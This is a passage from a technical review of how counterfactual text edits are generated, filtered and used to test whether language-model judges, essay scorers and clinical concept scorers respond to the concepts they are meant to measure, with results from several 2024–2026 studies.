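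Language models can adapt the wording to the sentence, but they may change more than the tester asked for. To limit that risk in Amazon product reviews, Klein gives gpt-oss-120b a review and an instruction to add or remove a property, such as negation, while keeping every fact and the strength of the opinion. The model returns only a list of phrases and their replacements, such as "fails" for "doesn't work". A program substitutes them by exact match, so the rest of the review can't change. The program then uses a word list ("not", "never", "no" and so on) to check that the negation appeared or disappeared as instructed. It also checks that no more than 35% of the words changed and that the length stayed about the same.

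The model may also leave a text unedited. A review whose writer never refers to themselves may have no natural place for "I" or "my", and a forced edit would be worse than none. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also lets its editor decline, and forbids it to correct even awkward phrasing. A separate model then judges each rewrite using only the original text, the new text and the target. Five automatic checks follow, including one that requires the new text's word count to be 0.75 to 1.30 times the original's.

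Checks on the edited text can cover both the target concept and related concepts. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if the target aspect has the desired sentiment and every other aspect keeps its original sentiment. After this filtering, an external evaluator looks for remaining contradictions, such as describing the same thing as "poor and smooth".

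That study uses predicted sentiment to decide whether an edit changed the target, which is risky if the edits are meant to test a scorer. Suppose neither the classifier that predicts sentiment nor the scorer can recognise sarcasm. The classifier will reject every sarcastic edit as a failure, so the test will leave out the cases that the scorer gets wrong.

### Pairs generated from a causal model

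Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate both texts of a pair from scratch in *LIBERTy*, instead of editing one into the other. They write a causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept's value from other concepts and random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text. Their three datasets contain forum posts about symptoms, personal statements from job applicants, and interviews in which nurses give a personnel officer details such as their age and department. From each interview, a model must predict whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. The texts average over 300 words, much longer than the one-sentence lobster review.

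To make a pair, the program first draws the noise and computes a value for each concept. It also picks a template, which sets the structure of the text, and a persona, which supplies incidental facts about the writer. GPT-4o writes the first text from these. The program then changes one concept, keeps the noise, template and persona the same, and recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o writes the second text from the new values. Its temperature is zero for both texts, because random variation could otherwise produce an entirely different story.

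One published pair changes a nurse's gender from male to female, and the nurse's department changes too, from psychiatry to intensive care. The equation for the department explains why:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

The program limits the result to the range 0 to 3. Male is coded as 1, and female and this nurse's race are both coded as 0. If the noise was, say, 0.8, the male nurse gets 1.7, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and the female nurse gets 1.2, which rounds to 1 (intensive care).

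Such a pair shows the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. A target edit, as defined earlier, would have changed the gender and left the nurse in psychiatry. The pair can still be used to test concept scores, because the program records every concept's value in both texts. The department score should change here, so a tester who expected it to stay the same would wrongly blame the scorer. But the pair can't show whether gender alone affects the department score, because the department changed too.

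The recorded values are only correct if GPT-4o put them into the text. Toker and colleagues had 13 annotators examine 349 single texts and 312 pairs. The annotators found the intended concept values, stated or clearly implied, in 100% of cases for the forum posts, 97.9% for the interviews and 84.7% for the job applications. They rated fluency at 4.85 out of 5 on average. They also rated how plausible it was that the same person could have written both texts in a pair if the concept had been different, giving an average of 4.44 overall and 4.07 for the job applications, the lowest of the three datasets. About 15% of the intended values in the job applications are missing or unclear, so a scorer that disagrees with the recorded value there may well be right.

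### People as the judges of an edit

Chen and colleagues set the strictest protocol for deciding whether the concept changed. Their concept is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some target edits widen the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others make it firmer, such as by removing "may". The off-target edits change only features such as formatting, register or clause order.

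One model writes each edit, and a model from a different family checks that the facts are the same, that the intended property changed and that the length is similar. These automatic steps discarded 24.2% of the candidates, mostly for their length. The judges being tested come from a third family, so no judge is tested on edits that a model from its own family wrote or approved.

Three annotators then independently labelled all 478 remaining pairs. They didn't know which sentence had been edited, the kind of edit or any model's output for it. They judged only whether the second sentence claims more than the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any kind of edit on which the annotators' average pairwise agreement fell below 0.75. Within the other kinds, they kept the pairs whose majority label matched the intended one.

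Of the 288 edits meant to change the concept, 246 were usable. The weakest kind restated a single observation as a general property, for example by changing the tense. Only 26 of those 45 edits were usable, although the annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time. For the rejected edits, they mostly agreed that the claim had not changed. Without the annotators' check, a judge that gave the same verdict on both versions would have looked insensitive to the concept.

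Of the 190 edits meant to preserve the concept, only 96 passed the checks. Two of the five kinds of edit made sentences longer, either by padding them or by elaborating on something already there. Both kinds fell below the agreement threshold, so all 92 of their items were removed. Of the 98 items in the other three kinds, 96 passed.

When the model padded a text, it added phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which look like filler but add claims that were not in the evidence. A majority of annotators judged that the claim had changed in 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated items. Revising the prompt three times did not stop the model from adding such phrases. Using a program to check for a fixed list of forbidden phrases reduced the 67.4% rate to 10.9%.

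Agreement stayed low even then, but for a different reason. One annotator thought that describing an entity more precisely changes the claim and marked 32 of the 46 new items as changed, while the other two almost never did. The instructions didn't cover this. As a result, the invariance that Chen and colleagues report doesn't cover added length, one of the surface cues researchers suspect most.

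### Language models as the judges of an edit

Klein checks the edits with two language models instead of new annotators, which makes it possible to check thousands of them. Klein gives each model the two texts in random order, without indicating which one was edited or which property should have changed. Each model reports whether the target and the nuisance are the same in both texts, rates the fluency of each text, and notes any other change in meaning. An off-target edit passes only if both models report that the target is unchanged and the nuisance has changed, with no loss of fluency and no other major change. For the Amazon reviews, the word list is used to determine whether the nuisance changed, and both models must also rate the opinion as equally strong in both texts.

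Klein tested this filter against the human labels in CEBaB, using 529 pairs that included 89 edits the majority of workers had judged as failed. The gpt-oss-120b model agreed with the majority on 92% of pairs, about as often as one worker agrees with the other four. Qwen3-32B agreed on 77% to 84%, mostly because it flagged changes that the workers did not. Together, the two models rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the correct ones. Of the pairs they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of the whole set.

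Klein also planted errors in edits that had already passed, 50 for each type of error and setting, and resubmitted them. The table shows how often the damaged edits still passed both models.

| Planted error | Still accepted by both models |
|---|---|
| Occupation changed | 0% |
| Opinion reversed | 6–8% |
| Text garbled | 0–10% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16–18% |
| One gendered word left unchanged | 18% |
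| Minor fact changed | 52–88% |
| None (same edit judged again) | 86–94% |

The filter catches gross errors well and deliberately tolerates changes to minor facts. It relies almost entirely on one other model to catch changes in the strength of an opinion, because gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of those errors. The filter is also noisy, since it rejected up to 14% of edits that it had accepted before (last row).

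The share of off-target edits that passed varied widely between datasets.

| Texts | Target | Property edited | Editor | Pairs judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and nurse biographies | occupation | gender | language model | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | first person | language model | 1,083 | 68% |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | negation | language model | 1,427 | 58% |
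| CEBaB reviews | service | food | crowd workers | 210 | 41% |
| Online comments | toxicity | Christian → Muslim | rule | 400 | 29% |
| Online comments | toxicity | Muslim or LGBTQ → Christian or straight | rule | 762 | 13% |

These figures can't be used to rank people, rules and language models as editors, because each edited different properties. Swapping pronouns and a first name is easier than changing only what a review says about the food. The low rate for CEBaB is partly due to the filter. Klein had selected pairs in which the human labels for service were the same, yet Qwen3-32B classified the service as changed in 38% of them.

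Klein's setup also breaks one of Chen and colleagues' rules, because gpt-oss-120b helps judge edits that it wrote. Two other language models, which had not written or filtered the edits, checked samples of the accepted Amazon edits. They marked 2% to 14% of the first-person edits and 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong. No human has checked these edits, so the true error rate is unknown.

### Where clean edits are hard to make

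Some concepts entail others. A clinical note that reports chest pain also reports pain, so no edit can remove the pain and keep the chest pain. Changing "chest pain" to "knee pain" changes only the narrower concept, while deleting the complaint changes both, unless the note mentions another pain. The tester needs to write down what every concept's score should be after each edit, or a correct change in the broader concept's score will look like interference. By contrast, the link between gender and department in the nurse interviews comes from an equation, and a writer could easily change one without the other.

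Evidence for a concept may also occur in several places. Suppose the note gives chest pain as the reason for the visit, lists a drug for angina and ends with a plan to investigate the pain. If an editor deletes only the first sentence, the other evidence remains and a scorer should still answer yes. Even a short text can still appear to support a concept after editing. One CEBaB edit was meant to hide the diner's opinion of the food, but two of the five labellers still read the edited text, "Every request was honored and very friendly staff," as praise for the food.

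Replacing phrases one at a time changes few words but can miss some that should change. A filter won't reliably catch these omissions. When gender errors were planted, biographies with one unchanged gendered word passed both models in 18% of cases. Generating a new text, as Toker and colleagues do, avoids leftover fragments but changes many more words.

Changing one property of a text often changes the intensity of another. Klein's editor added a negation by turning "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary", which is fainter praise. Removing the first person from "the worst movie I have ever seen" gives "the worst movie ever seen", a broader claim. If a sentiment score changes after an edit like Klein's, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the word "not" or a real difference in the opinion. Awkward wording causes a similar problem when a scorer gives clumsy texts lower scores.

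Stricter filtering reduces these errors but tends to remove subtle edits. Suppose half of the correct target edits are obvious and half are subtle, and a scorer responds to 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 0.65, but if the filter rejects all the subtle edits, the measured sensitivity is 0.90. This bias is likely to be worst when the scorer and the filter are similar models, because they will easily detect the same edits. Allowing the editor to decline difficult requests has the same effect.

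Klein tests for this by repeating the analysis with and without the filter. On CEBaB, CF*_N*, which measures how far a food edit moves the service score, ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 for the most accurate probes on all the edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so a comparison between scorers may hold under a selective filter even when the filter changes the size of the effect. As another precaution, Chen and colleagues report how many edits of each kind passed the filter next to the results for that kind.

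### Placebo edits

A placebo edit should resemble the edit it controls for in size and in the kind of words it changes. As a placebo for the swaps of group names in online comments, Klein also replaced "Christian" with "Protestant", which changes the same kind of word in the same kind of position. Klein's usual placebo, an ordinary synonym swap, may make the text less fluent. Qwen3-32B flagged a loss of fluency in 51% of the swaps in CEBaB reviews, but gpt-oss-120b flagged one in only 8%. If the 51% figure is closer to the truth, the placebo measures the effect of clumsy wording as well as of new wording, and it is a fair control only if the edits it controls for are equally clumsy.

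### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a whole text may also correct its spelling, make it longer or make it more polite, even if the instruction didn't ask for this. Swapping in a synonym doesn't make these changes, so it can't serve as a control for them. *RATE* (2024), a study of reward models (which score chatbot answers during training), addresses these unrequested changes by rewriting each text twice.

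Let *x* be a carelessly typed review that describes a rude waiter. The model rewrites *x* to make the waiter friendly, which gives *x*₁, and then rewrites *x*₁ to make the waiter rude again, which gives *x*₂. The spelling mistakes in *x* have probably disappeared from both rewrites. The usual comparison, between *x* and *x*₁, therefore mixes the effect of the waiter's manner with that of the spelling. Comparing *x*₂ with *x*₁ avoids this because the model has rewritten both texts.

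Suppose that a score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the concept, *g*(*c*), and one that depends on everything the model changes by accident, *h*(*z*). Write *c* for the rude waiter and *c*′ for the friendly one. Then

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₁) = *g*(*c*) − *g*(*c*′) + *h*(*z*) − *h*(*z*₁)

*s*(*x*₂) − *s*(*x*₁) = *g*(*c*) − *g*(*c*′) + *h*(*z*₂) − *h*(*z*₁)

If the accidental properties are much the same after both rewrites, *h*(*z*₂) and *h*(*z*₁) cancel on average, and the second line gives the effect of the concept alone. For example, with invented "poor service" scores of 0.80 for *x*, 0.25 for *x*₁ and 0.70 for *x*₂, the usual comparison gives an effect of 0.55 and the corrected one gives 0.45.

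The correction depends on the assumptions behind these formulas. The effects must be additive, so bad spelling must shift the score by the same amount whether the waiter is rude or friendly. The two rewrites must also have the same accidental effects on average. This assumption fails if each rewrite makes the text a little longer than the last. The second rewrite must also restore the concept to its original strength. If it makes the rude waiter merely inattentive, the corrected effect will be too small.

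The original and the double rewrite should have the same concept value, so the difference between their scores (0.10 in the example) shows how much the rewriting itself changes the score. The double rewrite is a placebo that changes about as much text as the edit does. *RATE* credits Nikolaos Ignatiadis in its acknowledgements with suggesting rewrites of rewrites to check whether the rewrites are perfect counterfactuals.

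Rewriting twice works better for reversals than for deletions. If the first rewrite removes all mention of the waiter, the model has to invent a new complaint about the service in the second, because the text no longer shows whether the original waiter was rude, slow or absent.

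## Scores that do not change when the concept changes

A scorer is insensitive to a concept if its score does not change after a verified edit adds, strengthens or reverses the concept. This is a failure only if the correct score changes, which it may not do on a coarse scale. Because most scorers are noisy, a score counts as unchanged if it moves no more than it does after a placebo edit or an unedited rerun.

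A few unchanged scores are weak evidence that a scorer ignores the concept. If none of 20 target edits changes the verdict, the true flip rate could still be as high as 14%, because a scorer with that rate would leave all 20 verdicts unchanged about 5% of the time.

### Judges that miss overreaching claims

The most thoroughly checked evidence concerns language-model judges. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, using the 246 concept-changing edits that human annotators had confirmed. At settings with an invariance (*S*) of at least 0.90, the judges kept the same verdict after an average of about 95% of the irrelevant edits (*S* = 0.945), but changed it after only about 32% of the concept-changing edits (sensitivity, *R* = 0.319).

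| Judge | *S* | *R*, all target edits | *R*, wider claims | *R*, firmer claims | Usable cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 9 |
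| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 6 |

Llama 4 Scout has the lowest sensitivity, yet it would have tied for first on an invariance test alone. Its verdicts do depend somewhat on the concept, since they changed after about 23 of the 246 target edits but only 2 of the 96 off-target ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that weak judges don't explain the result, because even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than 40% of the changes. But all seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and their developers' larger models may well do better. The study covers four domains but doesn't report results for each one, so it can't show whether the judges are equally insensitive in all four.

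Chen and colleagues overstate the gap in earlier work when they write that, to their knowledge, earlier evaluations of judges never measured sensitivity. Doddapaneni and colleagues planted known defects in responses in 2024 to see whether judges noticed, as *MAWILE* (2026) recounts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes a test in which a reliable judge should flip its decision. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs when an edit reversed the response. Chen and colleagues' contribution is to measure both rates for the same judges, using edits that people had checked.

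### Wider claims and firmer claims

Chen and colleagues use "scope edits" for edits that widen a claim and "strength edits" for edits that make it firmer. The table gives the average flip rate across the seven judges for each type, with the off-target edits for comparison.

| Edit | Kind | Number of edits | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" → "all") | scope | 31 | 44.5% |
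| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Restate one observation as a general property | scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | off-target | 22 | 8.4% |
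| Make the register more formal | off-target | 54 | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | off-target | 20 | 2.9% |

Overall, *R* was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). The gap was positive for all seven judges, although it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The observed gap was above that threshold but only about a third of the predicted size.

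Differences in the size of the edits probably don't explain this gap. Scope edits typically changed the sentence's length by 5.0% and strength edits by 5.3%. Scope edits usually made the sentence longer, while strength edits usually made it shorter. But the judges tended slightly to grade longer sentences as better supported, which should have made scope edits harder to catch. The gap also remained when Chen and colleagues looked only at edits that lengthened the sentence (0.149) or only at those that shortened it (0.073).

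The division into scope and strength is less well supported than the gap itself. Removing the conditions of an observation counts as a strength edit, but judges caught it more often than two of the four scope edits. This may be because dropping a phrase like "in laboratory tests" also makes a claim cover more situations. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues tried grouping the edits by whether they change an explicit statement of scope or a word for certainty or degree, which accounted for 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original grouping. With only seven types, neither figure is very informative. The clearest finding is that judges most often missed the removal of hedges and the addition of intensifiers.

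The language model that checked the edits before the annotators saw them showed the same pattern. It classified 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits as claiming more than the original sentence. These percentages are not sensitivities, because no person had confirmed the direction of the edits.

The paper's abstract also states that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body of the paper lists that effect as not measured.

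If concept scorers share this weakness, replacing "possible pneumonia" with "pneumonia" in a clinical note might not change the score for diagnostic certainty. Chen and colleagues' judges graded scientific claims, so someone would have to test this on clinical notes.

### Essay scorers

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, had already tested how essay scorers respond to eight kinds of edit, using essays by learners of English. They took three broad concepts from the scoring guides of English tests: conventions and accuracy, language complexity, and organisation. The scorers included BERT and RoBERTa, small language models trained on human scores, and larger models that were only prompted. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,100 essays from the TOEFL test.

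| Edit | Should | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | rise | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell words | fall | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Break subject–verb agreement | fall | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap words within sentences | fall | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
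| Make the language more complex | rise | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simplify the language | fall | −0.69 | −0.35 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | fall | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | fall | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Shuffling the words within sentences lowered BERT's scores sharply, but shuffling the sentences within an essay hardly lowered them. Both edits affected the prompted models' scores, though shuffling sentences had a weaker effect. The prompted models did worst on essays with simplified language. In a second set of essays by school students, simplifying the language even raised GPT-3.5's scores slightly, by 0.08.

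The models ranked in the opposite order on agreement with human raters. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, BERT reached 0.74 on the TOEFL essays, GPT-3.5 reached 0.41 and GPT-4 reached 0.38. Yet BERT's scores barely changed when the sentences were reordered.

The small effects are harder to interpret than the large ones. Wang and colleagues took the expected direction of each change from the scoring guides, but the direction alone doesn't show how much a human rater would have lowered the score of a shuffled essay. The simplified essays were also made from versions in which a model had corrected the errors. If their scores were compared with those of the uncorrected originals, as the paper's formula indicates, a reward for better grammar may have cancelled a penalty for simpler language.

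The more recent *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) complicates the conclusion that large models follow the scoring guides more fully. It examined 25 open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. A language model produced 104 essays, each degraded on one criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters, working separately, identified the intended criterion every time.

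For each criterion, Huang and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the degraded essays from the average for the originals. They then added this difference to a model's activations while it scored a degraded essay, a technique known as steering. Adding the grammar difference raised the score of an essay with bad grammar, but adding the difference for another criterion raised it almost as much. On average, the matching criterion's difference raised the score by 0.0074 points more than another criterion's did, or about 2% of the effect.

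A scorer can therefore lower its score after a grammar edit and again after a vocabulary edit without judging grammar and vocabulary separately. Huang and colleagues note that the models may be copying human raters, whose overall impression of an essay influences their marks for each criterion. Their experiment altered activations and did not measure how scores respond to edited essays. The models also agreed only modestly with human raters (the median correlation was 0.41), so the result may not hold for scorers in use. The experiment also does not update the 2024 figures, which describe models that developers have long since replaced.

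### Why a score may stay where it was

A score may stay the same after an edit because the edit is too weak, the scale is too coarse, the score is already at its ceiling, or other sentences still contain evidence of the concept. Each of these explanations has its own test, and a tester should check them before concluding that the scorer ignores the concept.

Having people rate the edited items too shows whether the edit was strong enough. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and models rated the same 64 items, some containing planted errors, from 0 to 100. In the multimodal condition, a colour error lowered people's ratings by about 20 points but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o's. The study's "type error" made no detectable difference to people's ratings, so a model score that stayed the same would have been correct for that error.

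Chen and colleagues' annotators judged only whether a claim went too far, not by how much. People may see removing a hedge as a smaller exaggeration than changing "some" to "all", which would explain part of the gap between strength and scope. Asking annotators to rate the size of each exaggeration would settle this.

The usual test for a coarse scale is to repeat the scoring on a finer one. Chen and colleagues planned this test but did not run it. Their results suggest that coarseness only partly explains the unchanged scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had nine usable cut-offs, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was less than half as sensitive. Coarseness remains a plausible cause for GLM 4.7 Flash, which had only two usable cut-offs.

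A model may not use all the levels of a finer scale. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used a nine-level scale for the severity of errors, but a human rater could reliably distinguish only six levels. The rater rarely used four of the half-point levels, and the language-model judges used them even less.

With open models, a tester can detect changes too small to alter the most likely grade by looking at the probability of each possible grade, as Huang and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.9 and grade 4 a probability of 0.1. Its expected grade is 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.1. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected grade rises to 3.4, although the most likely grade is still 3. Wang and colleagues calculated BERT's scores for the TOEFL essays from probabilities in a similar way, so a coarse scale can't explain why shuffling the sentences barely changed those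 scores.

A score near the top of the scale has little room to rise. If a scorer already gives a review 96 out of 100 for "poor service", making the waiter ruder can add at most 4 points. Using texts that score near the middle of the scale avoids this problem, as does an edit that moves the concept the other way. A text that scores near the middle with one scorer may be close to the maximum with another. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

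The opposite limit may have affected Wang and colleagues' second set of essays. The students who wrote them already used simple language and often organised their essays poorly, so simplifying or shuffling the text did less to lower its quality.

In longer texts, the edit may have left other evidence of the concept, as in the earlier clinical note, where signs of chest pain appeared in several passages. Testers can check for this by changing each passage separately and then all of them together. If the score changes only after the joint edit, the remaining evidence had kept it from changing before. A score that stays the same even after the joint edit has failed to respond. Remaining evidence is unlikely to explain Chen and colleagues' results, because each of their claims was a single sentence.

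### A graded series of edits

A series of edits that strengthens the concept step by step can distinguish these explanations when a single edit can't, which is often the case. The table below shows invented scores for "poor service" on a scale from 0 to 100. Every version of the review begins "Excellent lobster and decor", and only the description of the waiter changes.

| Ending of the review | People | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Scorer D |
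|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. and the waiter was friendly | 5 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| 2. but the waiter was a little slow | 25 | 0 | 85 | 10 | 40 |
| 3. but the waiter was slow and forgot our drinks | 45 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 40 |
| 4. but the waiter was rude and forgot our drinks | 70 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 5. but the waiter was rude, forgot our drinks and swore at us | 95 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 40 |

If the tester had tested only the change from version 3 to version 4, and counted the concept as present at a score of 50 or more, none of the four scorers' classifications would have changed, although people's ratings rose by 25 points.

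Across the full series, only scorer D shows no response at all. Scorer A follows people's ratings but uses only three grades, so a finer scale might help. Scorer B reaches its maximum at version 3, so the tester should try it on milder complaints. Scorer C responds to every step, but its score rises by only 20 points where people's ratings rise by 90. Because C puts the versions in the right order, a lower cut-off would make its verdicts more useful. If placebo edits typically moved C's score by 6 points, no single 5-point step would stand out from the noise, but the 20-point rise across the series would.

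Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, test a scoring system that resembles a concept bottleneck model. GPT-5 models extract features such as signs of collaboration from students' short answers, and a transparent regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan randomly altered between 5% and 50% of the characters in 545 answers. The average score was 3.11 before the changes and stayed between 2.98 and 3.21 with up to 30% of the characters altered. It then fell to 2.80 at 35%, 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%, as the answers became unreadable.

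The test measures personal and professional skills, so spelling is off target and the flat part of the series is what the designers wanted. A tester who had stopped at 30% would have concluded that spelling errors never affect the score. A flat result for a target edit likewise covers only the strengths that the tester tried.

If a score stays flat across a strong series, as scorer D's does, the model may not detect the change, or it may detect the change without adjusting the score. A strong prior about the answer could cause the second. Chen and colleagues found a likely example while building their edits. An early version of their procedure kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. In one check, the model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time with a note stating that the change was present but didn't matter.

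A model's written feedback can also help show whether it detected an edit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo comment on the original and edited essays, then asked annotators to identify the edits from the comments alone. The annotators succeeded for all the essays with more complex language, but for only 32% of the simplified essays and 20% of those with sentences shuffled throughout. The edits that changed GPT-4's scores least also tended to be hard to identify from its comments, which suggests that the model often didn't detect them.

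A probe can test whether a model's activations contain information that is missing from its stated score. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) asked 22 open models to grade the strength of the evidence for medical claims. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. Probes on the same models' activations recovered the grade with a median AUROC of 0.718, where 0.5 is chance.

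This doesn't show that the models recognised strong evidence, because the grades in the data were closely tied to each claim's source and writing style. Tayebi Arasteh found that the probes relied largely on wording and did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. Running the probe on the same target edits would be more informative. If the probe's score rises when an edit strengthens the evidence described in a claim, and stays the same when an edit changes only the style, the model registers the change in evidence even though its stated grade does not change.

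## Scores that report a concept the text no longer supports

When an edit deletes a concept and the score stays the same, the scorer has missed the change and may be reporting a concept that is no longer in the text. A concept is hallucinated if a scorer reports it as present when the text neither states nor implies it. These five notes show that a surprising "yes" is not always a hallucination.

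| Text of the note | Concept | Status | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports chest pain. | chest pain | stated | yes |
| Medications: calcium acetate, valganciclovir, furosemide. | kidney failure | implied | yes, according to medical annotators |
| History: cough. Plan: investigate the chest pain. | chest pain | deleted from the history, still in the plan | yes |
| Patient denies chest pain. | chest pain | named and denied | no |
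| Patient reports a cough. | chest pain | not mentioned | not stated |

A "yes" to chest pain is a clear hallucination only for the last note. It is also wrong for the note with the denial, but that note contains the words "chest pain", which the scorer could have misread, and that error needs a different fix.

The definition depends on the text, so a scorer that correctly reports a patient's disease still hallucinates it if the note gives no sign of the disease. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' discharge summaries with the earlier notes from the same hospital stays. A language model found support in those notes for only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the summaries. The other facts are not necessarily wrong, since physicians also record new decisions and conclusions of their own.

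### The argument from deletion

Testers use deletions to detect hallucinated concepts, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. The edit removed all the evidence for the concept.
2. The correct score is now "absent" or "not stated".
3. The scorer still reports the concept.
4. Therefore the score did not depend on the evidence that the edit removed.

Removing all the evidence for a concept is hard. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 823 pairs of a discharge summary and a medical concept, is the source of the kidney-failure example. GPT-5 answered that kidney failure was unrelated to the note because the note never mentioned it, but the medical annotators disagreed. The drugs listed in the note suggest kidney failure. Calcium acetate controls phosphate in dialysis patients, furosemide removes excess fluid, and valganciclovir is an antiviral that kidney-transplant patients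 often take. An editor who deleted every mention of kidney failure but left the drug list would not have removed the concept. Each drug also has other uses, so deleting one of the three would weaken the evidence for kidney failure, but the text might still support it.

Implied diagnoses are common. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, classifies as implicit 57% of the diagnoses that its notes support. That figure probably overstates the share that needs real inference, because a diagnosis counts as explicit only if its full title or every content word appears verbatim. A myocardial infarction written only as "MI" would count as implicit.

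Notes also repeat facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found 32.0% in more than one place. When they tried to delete facts completely, a panel of language models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

Searching only for a concept's name can miss other evidence of it in the text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a check for absent conditions that searches a patient's record for the condition's official title and a list of synonyms, and acknowledges that the check could miss a condition recorded under another name. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to copy out, in separate lists, the phrases that name a diagnosis, the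 associated symptoms and the associated medications. An editor could search more thoroughly by working through all three lists.

Deleting one of several passages is sometimes enough to remove a text's support for a concept. Another of Yang and colleagues' concepts is the removal of tissue from a thoracic vertebra, through the skin, for diagnosis. One passage documents the biopsy, and another, more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) away, documents a procedure through the skin. Neither passage alone supports the whole concept, so deleting either one removes that support.

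After an edit deletes all the text that supports a concept, the correct score is "no" on a yes/no scale and "not stated" on a scale with that option. Confusing an unmentioned concept with a denied one can cause errors later in a pipeline. *NSIDDx* (2026), a framework for ranking possible diagnoses, describes a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The system counted seven symptoms as absent, but a language model had inferred six of those absences without any explicit denial. The correct diagnosis received a slightly negative score.

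If the scorer still reports the concept after a clean deletion, the deleted evidence was not necessary for that score in that text. The scorer may still have used the evidence before the edit and then relied on something else, such as its prior, afterward. Adding the deleted sentence to a note with a low score would test this. If the score rises, the scorer can use the evidence but doesn't always need it.

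### Silent deletions in clinical timelines

Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, ran a deletion test on 1,000 synthetic clinical notes. Each note mentions a diagnosis and the start of a treatment. The system decides whether the diagnosis came first, the treatment came first or the two overlapped, but it may decline to answer. Declining plays the same role as answering "not stated" does in concept scoring, which is a different task. The most common relation accounts for 35.4% of the notes.

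Andrew tested two systems. One is built on BioClinicalBERT, a small clinical language model, and trained to recognise notes that lack the evidence. The other is Mistral Small 3.2, a larger model that Andrew only prompted.

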